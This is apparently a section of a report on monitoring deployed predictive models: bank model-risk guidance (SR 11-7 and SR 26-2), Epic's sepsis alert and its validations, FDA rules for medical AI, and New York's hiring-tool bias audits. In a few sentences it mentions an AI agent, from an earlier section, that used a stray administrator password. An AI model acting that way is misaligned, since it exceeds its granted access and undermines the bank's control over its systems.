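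The agencies' example of back-testing was value at risk, a forecast of the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%. The bank learns each outcome within a day, and at 1% it should see two or three larger losses over 250 trading days. A lender waits much longer for outcomes because of the label delay. For models with long horizons, SR 11-7 therefore called for "early warning" metrics, which measure performance from very shortly after release, followed by full back-tests. Comparing early defaults among loans of the same age, as the previous section described, would be one such metric.

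Under SR 11-7, banks were to set their own thresholds in advance. If outcomes consistently fell outside them, the bank was to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model, and then test the old and new versions against the same real outcomes. Banks were also to review every model at least once a year. The guidance contained no numeric thresholds and did not mention the PSI.

### How examiners used it

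Examination reports are confidential, so the best public evidence of how examiners applied SR 11-7 comes from their manuals. The OCC's handbook *Model Risk Management* (2021) turned the guidance into a list of checks. Examiners considered whether the bank had documented how often it monitored each model's performance, which metrics and thresholds it used, and why. They read a sample of validation reports. They also checked whether monitoring had begun as soon as the model went into use, whether the bank's assessment of its override rate was reasonable, and whether poor results had led to action.

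The FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025) told examiners to consider similar questions, such as whether test results were within the bank's own error tolerance and whether any model that had failed validation was still in use. The answers could affect the bank's overall supervisory rating. However, the FDIC told examiners not to criticise a bank with few, simple models merely because it had not addressed every item, particularly if this caused no weakness. The manuals list questions examiners could ask, but do not record how often they asked them or whether banks' models became more accurate as a result.

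### The scope of SR 26-2

According to the San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), SR 11-7 applied to every banking organisation the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to its size and use of models. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. The great majority of US banks are smaller, but SR 26-2 may still cover a smaller bank that has many complex models or goes beyond traditional community banking.

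SR 26-2 covers statistical models and other conventional machine learning, such as a model that predicts loan defaults. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies left each bank to choose suitable controls for them through its own governance. The agent in the first section that used a stray administrator password would be outside the guidance.

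The guidance also covers a narrower range of failures. In 2011 the agencies defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences, including damage to a bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve and its partners now define it as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A model update that doubles errors for a small group of applicants may cost the bank little, and SR 26-2 gives the bank little reason to look for such a problem. In its old handbook, by contrast, the OCC told examiners to check whether a bank looked for bias in data and model outcomes during validation.

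### The detail of SR 26-2

The passage on ongoing monitoring has shrunk from about 800 words to 128. According to the new passage, a bank evaluates whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. If the model does not, the bank may need to correct its outputs by hand, adjust the model or redevelop it, depending on the bank's policy. A monitoring plan "may" include regular checks on the model's known limitations and procedures for responding to problems.

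| | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Process verification | Checks on data, code and reports | No mention |
| Benchmarking | Part of ongoing monitoring | An option when validating a model's design |
| Overrides | Track the reasons and the results | No mention |
| Back-testing | Explained at length | Named as one form of outcomes analysis |
| Early-warning metrics | Expected for models with long horizons | No mention |
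| Frequency | Review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model, new data and the model's importance |
| Results persistently outside the bank's thresholds | A change to the model "is warranted" | A change "may be warranted" |

For a lender, the most important thing SR 26-2 dropped from earlier guidance is probably the early-warning metrics. Outcomes analysis still compares model outputs with real-world outcomes, but its form depends on the data available. A bank could follow that advice by waiting two years for its loans to mature before making the comparison.

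SR 26-2 is also less specific about models from outside suppliers. In 2011 the agencies told banks to expect suppliers to monitor their own products and disclose the results. Banks were also told to monitor each product using their own outcomes and to have a plan in case the supplier stopped supporting it. Under SR 26-2, a bank should still understand a supplier's model and monitor whether it remains accurate and fit for purpose, even if the supplier withholds the code. The guidance no longer mentions monitoring and disclosure by suppliers or the contingency plan. The agencies have proposed separate guidance on suppliers and other third parties, which may add more detail. In November they extended the public comment period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

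### The enforceability of SR 26-2

SR 26-2 states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory criticism is an examiner's formal finding that a bank has a problem it must fix. It is milder than a fine or a public order, but banks take it seriously. An examiner therefore cannot issue such a finding against a bank that never back-tests a model merely because the bank departed from SR 26-2.

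A footnote to that sentence keeps two routes open. The agencies may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice, which is, roughly, imprudent conduct that exposes a bank to abnormal risk of loss. Several binding rules remain relevant:

- Fair lending law applies to a model that discriminates, whether or not the bank monitors it.
- The FDIC's manual cites safety and soundness standards that require appropriate internal controls, information systems and audits.
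- Capital rules, as the OCC noted in its 2021 handbook, require certain banks to review and validate some of their models on an ongoing basis.

None of this creates a general duty to monitor a loan model. If a bank's model understated default risk, as in the first section's example, an examiner could have cited the lack of early-warning metrics under SR 11-7 as a departure from supervisory expectations. Now the examiner would have to connect the missing metrics to a broken law or a danger to the bank. That would be hard if the loans were a small part of a large, profitable bank's business and the model was equally wrong for every group.

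The legal change is smaller than it looks, because SR 11-7 was never a binding regulation. The footnote cites the agencies' own 2021 rules on the role of guidance, which already ruled out criticism for non-compliance with guidance alone. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had classified SR 11-7 as a "rule". But that finding was made under a law on which agency documents must go to Congress for review, and it did not make the guidance enforceable. The practical change may be larger, because the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance to national banks, also withdrew the examiners' handbook and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

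### The case for the change and the objections

The agencies based the change on supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. They argue that similar models can carry different risks at different banks, so practices that suit one bank may not suit another. A yearly review of a model that forecasts branches' demand for cash, for example, takes staff away from a loan model whose errors could lose the bank far more money. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a briefing by the consultancy Patomak, suggests that banks could keep annual reviews for only their most important models. In 2025 the OCC clarified that the old guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests that some banks or examiners had read it too strictly.

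The burden was probably real, but neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's bulletin includes an estimate of its cost. The lack of numeric thresholds is easier to defend, because SR 11-7 had none either and a single PSI cut-off for all banks would have caused frequent false alarms in small portfolios.

The main objection is that banks may lack the incentive to catch problems early. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC observed that staff are less likely to challenge a model when its results favour them, and that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times. A model that understates default risk brings in extra business at first, so staff are under the least pressure to question it while the problem is growing. Examiners can make up for this by asking for back-tests. Banks have their own reason to monitor because they bear the losses on bad loans, but that reason is much weaker when the errors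 harm only the applicants they refuse. It is too early to know whether banks have cut back on monitoring since April.

Other policies may add to the effect. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator was concerned that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

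The article in American Banker also objects to the exclusion of generative and agentic AI, because the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. It accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed their adoption. It also argues that guidance on individual models was a poor fit for networks of agents, in which one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to deal with these risks themselves. The footnote on violations of law and unsafe practices supports that view but doesn't help a bank decide what to measure.

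### Generative and agentic AI since April 2026

In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. Such a request asks banks and the public for comments and creates no duties. The agencies had apparently not issued it by early December.

By June 2026, examiners had already begun to ask banks about AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so this material could reach many banks too small to be the main audience of SR 26-2.

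The most substantial federal document so far is a framework for examiners, announced on 4 November in the OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, following a recent executive order. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 covers the rest. In the framework, the OCC (2026) advises that controls may depend more on what a system can do than on how sophisticated it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

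Performance monitoring is one of the framework's 16 components. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), metrics, thresholds and escalation may vary with a system's autonomy and the possible consequences of failure. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring rare events matters for agents like the one with the stray password, whose unsafe step would not show up in an average.

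The framework does not close the gap that SR 26-2 left. It is for OCC examiners, so it does not commit the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework and that it creates no enforceable standards. A national bank with a customer chatbot can now anticipate some of an examiner's questions, but it still has no official standard for how often to test the chatbot or at what error rate to switch it off.

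## A hospital sepsis alert and the US rules for medical AI

A hospital often learns within days whether a prediction was right, while a bank may wait years. But doctors act on the predictions, which changes the outcomes that a monitoring team later uses as labels. The best-documented case is an alert for sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* cites an official estimate that one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

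Epic Systems, whose health record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Epic developed the model, a form of logistic regression, on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score reaches a cut-off the hospital has chosen. By 2021, 170 Epic customers with hundreds of hospitals between them were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

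### The Michigan validation

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model. They used 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). They defined sepsis much as Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention do, and excluded scores made after clinicians had intervened. Michigan's cut-off was a score of 6. The published percentages imply roughly these counts.

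| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,100 | 6,900 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,800 | 31,500 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,900 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its precision was 12%, so staff had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics by three hours after sepsis began, so about one alert in 38 was for a patient whose treatment it might have sped up.

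The study also measured how well the scores ranked patients, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

Much of the gap came from the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by recognising patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. A later Michigan study supports this explanation. *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the model's accuracy was 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to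 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that Michigan's cut-off was low and would suit a team that wanted to flag more patients. A higher cut-off would produce fewer false alerts, but the model would then miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The choice of cut-off also cannot explain the low AUC, which takes every cut-off into account. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which the system was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. An association doesn't prove that the alerts saved lives, but deaths are a more important measure than the AUC.

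### Alerts during the pandemic

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid hospitalisation, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) checked this complaint against the records of four health systems. It counted at most one alert per patient per day and compared alerts in the third week before each system's first Covid case with those in the third week after it.

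| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise in the last row came from the hospitals cancelling planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. If none of the missing patients would have caused an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise reflects the 43% increase in the number of alerts.

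Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. Covid patients were often very ill, and some probably met the criteria for sepsis. An alert count has the limits of label-free measures described in the section on loan models. Its advantage over a PSI is that every alert takes up staff time, so a surge can do harm even if the model is as accurate as before. A daily count with a threshold would have shown the surge without relying on nurses to complain.

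### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own past patients. The company also changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when Epic developed the first version, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The old version scored the same patients, running silently in the background. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it did better at every site. The study also found the cut-off at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

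| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that cut-off | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The cut-offs differ so much that one hospital cannot safely copy another's. With Emory's cut-off of 37, Michigan would catch well under 60% of its cases. The last row also overstates the sensitivity. Epic advises against relying on first-hour scores if there is no blood count yet, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan the model caught 60% of the remaining 70% of cases, or about 42% of all cases. Staff there would have had to respond to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began in the next 12 hours.

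Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in New England, for five and a half months in 2024. They counted the sepsis cases among 198,494 encounters using three definitions. They found 5,832 cases with Sepsis-3 (AUC 0.89), 3,881 with a definition designed for public health surveillance (AUC 0.85) and 2,366 with one based on Medicare's quality rules (AUC 0.94). The patients and scores were the same each time, so a hospital that changes its definition of sepsis could mistake the resulting change in AUC for drift. Dutta and colleagues detected no drift when they checked performance week by week with fixed definitions.

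TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of 22 studies in which the sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65. Epic objected that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, but by its own figures, more than 100 organisations still used the original sepsis model as of August 2025, compared with 95 using the new one.

### When treatment changes the labels

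Suppose a hospital's sepsis model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the other 900 would develop sepsis. Doctors give all 100 flagged patients the extra treatment, which prevents half of the 40 cases.

| | If nobody acted on the alerts | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Sepsis among 900 other patients | 20 | 20 |
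| Precision | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |
| Other patients who stayed free of sepsis | 97.8% | 97.8% |

The recorded precision is 20%, although the model was right about 40 of the 100 flagged patients. Recorded precision falls as the alert helps prevent more cases. It would also be 20% if the model had deteriorated, so that only 20 of the flagged patients were heading for sepsis, and treatment had prevented none of the cases. Only the deteriorated model should be repaired.

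Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published hospital model whose true AUC was 0.86. As they increased the share of flagged patients who were treated and the chance that the treatment worked, the recorded AUC fell as low as 0.24, far worse than guessing, even though the model had not changed. In the extreme case, treatment saved every patient the model had correctly flagged, so the only cases left in the records were those it had missed.

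Alerts can also bias a model's measured accuracy upward. Under Sepsis-3, researchers infer a suspected infection from a doctor's orders for antibiotics and a laboratory culture. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the records will show a case of sepsis that the model apparently predicted. In their 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the new version's accuracy. They consider a large effect less likely because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. The second reason is weak, since the old alerts could already have been affecting doctors' orders.

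Retraining can make a model worse if its predictions have changed how the patients in the new data were treated. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, give the example of QRISK3, which predicts a patient's risk of heart disease over ten years. Doctors prescribe statins to patients with high scores, and some of these patients then avoid the disease. A new model trained on their records would underestimate the risk for similar patients. In the sepsis example, a retrained model would predict a 20% risk for patients whose risk without treatment is 40%. If the hospital's cut-off were 30%, these patients would no longer trigger an alert, and doctors might not treat them in time.

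### Measuring accuracy once doctors act on alerts

Before launch, a hospital can run the model silently, as Mass General Brigham did. Doctors never see the scores, so the scores cannot affect the labels. However, this delays launch by some months, during which patients get no benefit from a model that may be good. A silent run also cannot reveal drift that begins after launch.

A hospital can keep part of this advantage by continuing to withhold scores from a random group of patients, called a hold-out set. Doctors treat these patients as they would without the model, so the hospital can use their outcomes to measure the model's accuracy without bias and to retrain it safely. In the example, estimating a precision of 40% to within ten percentage points would take about 92 patients whom the model would have flagged. The hospital would have to withhold scores from about 920 patients to find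 that many. About 37 of the 92 would develop sepsis, and the alerts would have prevented about 18 of those cases.

Chislett and colleagues nevertheless argue that hold-out sets are generally necessary, because an inaccurate model could eventually harm far more people. They compare three ways of choosing the patients. Random selection gives the best data but usually happens without consent. Withholding scores from whole hospitals is simpler, but the quality of care then depends on where a patient lives. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but the new model may be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Chislett and colleagues also accept that a hold-out set may be unjustifiable, even with consent, if patients could be seriously harmed. Sepsis seems a likely example, at least once a hospital has good evidence that its alerts save lives.

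A hospital that wants every patient to benefit can instead study those whom doctors chose not to treat. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues from the University of California and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worked out when this is valid. Average measures such as the AUC are misleading because most untreated patients have low scores. The hospital should compare outcomes over time among untreated patients with the same score. For example, about 40% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% should develop sepsis. This works if doctors' treatment decisions depend only on the score and other recorded facts.

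Doctors also notice things that the records leave out. If they treat the patients who look sickest, perhaps only 30% of the untreated group will develop sepsis. The comparison can still detect change as long as the ten-point gap stays the same, because a rise from 30% to 40% would mean that risk has risen by ten points for everyone with that score. The comparison fails if the gap changes, for example because doctors come to trust the model more.

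The method also takes longer when doctors trust the alert more. To collect 92 untreated patients, the hospital needs 184 alerts if doctors treat half of the flagged patients, and 1,840 if they treat 95%. Feng and colleagues used simulations to examine how too much trust in a model can delay the detection of a decline in its performance. They also applied their method to records of nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the Covid pandemic, it raised an alarm for a model that was never updated, while a continually retrained model stayed well calibrated.

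Ansari and colleagues propose calculating what would have happened without the alerts. The hospital estimates how much the treatment reduces the risk of sepsis in the patients who receive it. Suppose the reduction is 20 percentage points, and the alerts have raised the share of patients treated from 5% to 15%. The alerts then prevented sepsis in 20% of the additional 10% of patients treated, which is 2% of all patients, or 20 of the 1,000. The hospital adds these 20 cases to the 20 it recorded among flagged patients and gets the true precision of 40%. In a simulation with a million patients, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones.

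The correction requires an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, which is difficult to get because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients. A simple comparison of treated and untreated patients could suggest that antibiotics cause sepsis. If the hospital overestimated the reduction by five points, it would calculate a precision of 45%. The method also assumes that the model makes one prediction per patient. The Epic Sepsis Model makes one every 15 minutes, so the method would need further development before a hospital could use it for that model.

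The last row of the table allows a simpler, partial check. If the model influences doctors only through its alerts, it cannot change the outcomes of patients it does not flag, so a hospital can count sepsis cases among those patients without correcting for the model's influence. A rise from 20 to 40 per 900 would be a reason to investigate, although sicker patients could also cause it. This check reveals missed cases but not false alerts.

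Some hospitals may prefer to track sepsis deaths directly. This avoids distorted labels, but the death rate also depends on the season, the available treatments and whether doctors pay attention to the alerts. Ansari and colleagues therefore consider it a poor substitute for measuring the model's performance. The death rate is still worth tracking, because an accurate model may not justify the work it creates if it doesn't prevent deaths.

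### How many hospitals check their models

According to a University of Minnesota research brief, Nong and colleagues analysed responses from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Local checks were more common at hospitals that had built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

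These differences mean that hospitals can't rely on each other's results. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study in which the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A small hospital that buys a model but lacks the staff to test it may have no evidence of how well it works for its own patients.

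A newer report from the federal health technology office (ASTP), *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025), found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Most of those hospitals had evaluated models for accuracy and bias and had evaluated or monitored them after launch, but fewer had done so for all or most of their models. Hospitals reported their own practices in both surveys. A single check soon after launch could count as an evaluation, so the figures probably overstate how many hospitals keep monitoring their models.

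### Which tools the FDA regulates

The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software, which helps with decisions about patients. To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decision using ordinary medical information, and must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

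A program that lists the recommended antibiotics for a diagnosed infection and links to the guidelines would probably be exempt, while one that looks for bleeding on a brain scan would be a device. In 2022 the FDA cited software that warns of a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as an example of a device. Epic's first model had spread widely by then, which the Michigan researchers attributed partly to "loose federal regulations".

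The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Covington adds that the overall approach is unchanged, so a sepsis alarm probably still counts as a device. However, more software can now reach hospitals without FDA review, leaving hospitals and suppliers to monitor it.

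### Changing a model after authorisation

A manufacturer generally needs the FDA's permission before it makes a significant change to an authorised device. This would be slow for a model that needs retraining twice a year. In 2022 Congress gave a legal basis to the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the agency's current guidance on such plans for AI, issued in August 2025. The FDA published an earlier final version in December 2024, which added advice on version control, according to RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory specialists.

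A plan has three parts. Suppose a company wants to retrain a sepsis model twice a year with the same inputs.

- The description of modifications states exactly this change and how often the company will make it.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It might require a sensitivity of at least 80% and a precision of at least 15% on patients the developers did not use for training.
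- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the change, such as the danger that a retrained model does worse for older patients, and explains how the tests control those risks.

The company could release a new version with a sensitivity of 83% and a precision of 16% to hospitals without another application, but it would need one for a version with a sensitivity of 78%. It would generally also need a new application to change the model's intended use, for example to predicting heart failure.

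Biased labels could undermine such a plan. If the training and test data come from hospitals where doctors act on the alerts, a retrained model that predicts a risk of 20% will match the recorded outcomes. The original model, which predicts 40%, will look badly calibrated even though its prediction is correct for untreated patients. The retrained model could therefore pass every test in the protocol and still be more dangerous than the original. A company can reduce this risk by specifying test data from a hold-out set of patients whose alerts are withheld, or from hospitals that run the model without showing doctors its alerts.

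### Recommendations and binding duties

The FDA's most detailed advice on monitoring is in its draft guidance of January 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their life. It recommends a performance monitoring plan that describes how the manufacturer will detect changes in performance and investigate causes such as changes in patients, input data and clinical use. The plan should also cover updates, corrective action and how the manufacturer will inform users. The draft leaves the choice of measures, thresholds and frequency to the manufacturer.

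The draft was still not final during 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its lower-priority B-list. MedTech Dive reported that the head of the FDA's device centre said during 2026 that it still planned to issue final guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

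In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The request, which set no policy, covered which metrics and data sources people use, how they detect drift, what should trigger a response and how clinicians' behaviour affects results. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on several topics, including monitoring after release.

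Final guidance would not be binding either, because FDA guidance does not create legally enforceable responsibilities, as Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out. Binding duties come from laws, regulations and the conditions of each device's authorisation.

| | Scope | Detail on monitoring | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on adverse event reports | All devices, with or without AI | Which events to report and by when, but no performance measures | Binding on manufacturers and hospitals |
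| Conditions of an authorisation, including a change control plan | One device | Can be exact, with tests and limits for that device | Binding on the manufacturer |
| Guidance on change control plans | AI devices whose makers want a plan | Explains the parts of a plan but sets no numeric limits | Recommendation |
| Draft lifecycle guidance | AI devices | Lists what a monitoring plan should contain | Draft recommendation |
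| Request for comment | AI devices in use | Questions only | None |

Under the rules on adverse events, a manufacturer must usually tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. A company that ignores these duties risks a warning letter, a court order or the seizure of its products.

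Adverse event reports are poorly suited to detecting drift. If a sepsis model's sensitivity falls from 60% to 50%, it misses 50 of every 100 patients with sepsis instead of 40. No doctor can tell which ten are the additional misses, and each case looks like the ordinary failure of an imperfect model. The hospital would find the decline only by measuring the share of sepsis patients the model misses, which the reporting rules do not require.

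The conditions of an authorisation can fill this gap for a particular device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that, by law, a manufacturer can make a change under an authorised plan without a new application only if the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective. A plan can also include performance requirements and a duty to notify users. However, a manufacturer that does not intend to change its model does not need a plan, even though an unchanged model is just as exposed to drift. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of heart-imaging software, cites research by Dolin and colleagues which found that only about 9% of FDA-approved AI models had plans for surveillance after release.

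These duties fall mainly on manufacturers, while hospitals hold the patient records needed to detect a decline. The division is less clear when a hospital builds its own model. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposed both treating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

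## Hiring tools in New York and the monitoring of fairness

In the 2023 hospital survey, 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models had checked them for accuracy, but only 44% had checked them for bias. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The tests compare how often the tool selects people from different groups, so they don't require labels.

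### Selection rates and impact ratios

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The rules that accompany the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) define a group's impact ratio as its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75.

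In 1978, federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule as a rough guide to such ratios. They generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. An employer could still defend the practice by showing that it measured what the job required. New York's rule uses the federal calculation but not the 0.8 cut-off.

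Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor then calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. The scoring rate can hide a large difference at the top of the scale. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and half of each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, and that includes 15% of the men and 5% of the women, a woman is a third as likely as a man to get an interview.

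### Chance and small groups

An impact ratio does not show how easily chance could have produced it. A standard test divides the gap between two selection rates by the variation that chance alone would cause:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, a z above about 2 is hard to attribute to chance.

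| Applicants in each group | Selected | Impact ratio | z | Probability of so large a gap by chance | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 and 30 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 14% | 0.51 to 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 400 and 300 | 0.75 | 4.7 | About 3 in a million | 0.66 to 0.85 |

The tool may well treat men and women alike if the data cover 100 applicants in each group, but it almost certainly does not if they cover 1,000 in each. Even with the larger groups, the range still extends above 0.8.

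The four-fifths rule ignores sample size. If a tool selects men and women at the same true rate of 35%, and 100 of each apply, the ratio of the lower observed selection rate to the higher will fall below 0.8 by chance in about one audit in four. The rule can also miss real differences. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the tool selects 40% of the men and 36% of the women, the ratio is 0.9, which passes, although 400 fewer women than men go forward and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (z = 5.8).

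New York requires separate calculations for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations matter because opposite differences can cancel out. Suppose a tool selects 50% of Black men, 30% of Black women, 30% of white men and 50% of white women, and the four groups are the same size. Every comparison by sex or by race alone gives a ratio of 1, yet Black women have a ratio of 0.6.

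Dividing applicants more finely also makes the groups smaller. In one of the city's examples, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Having more groups also tends to reduce the lowest ratio by chance, because the auditor compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. The city's example has 14 combined groups. If each had 100 members and a true selection rate of 50%, the observed rates would typically range from about 41.5% to 58.5% by chance. The lowest impact ratio would then be around 0.71, even though the true rates were equal.

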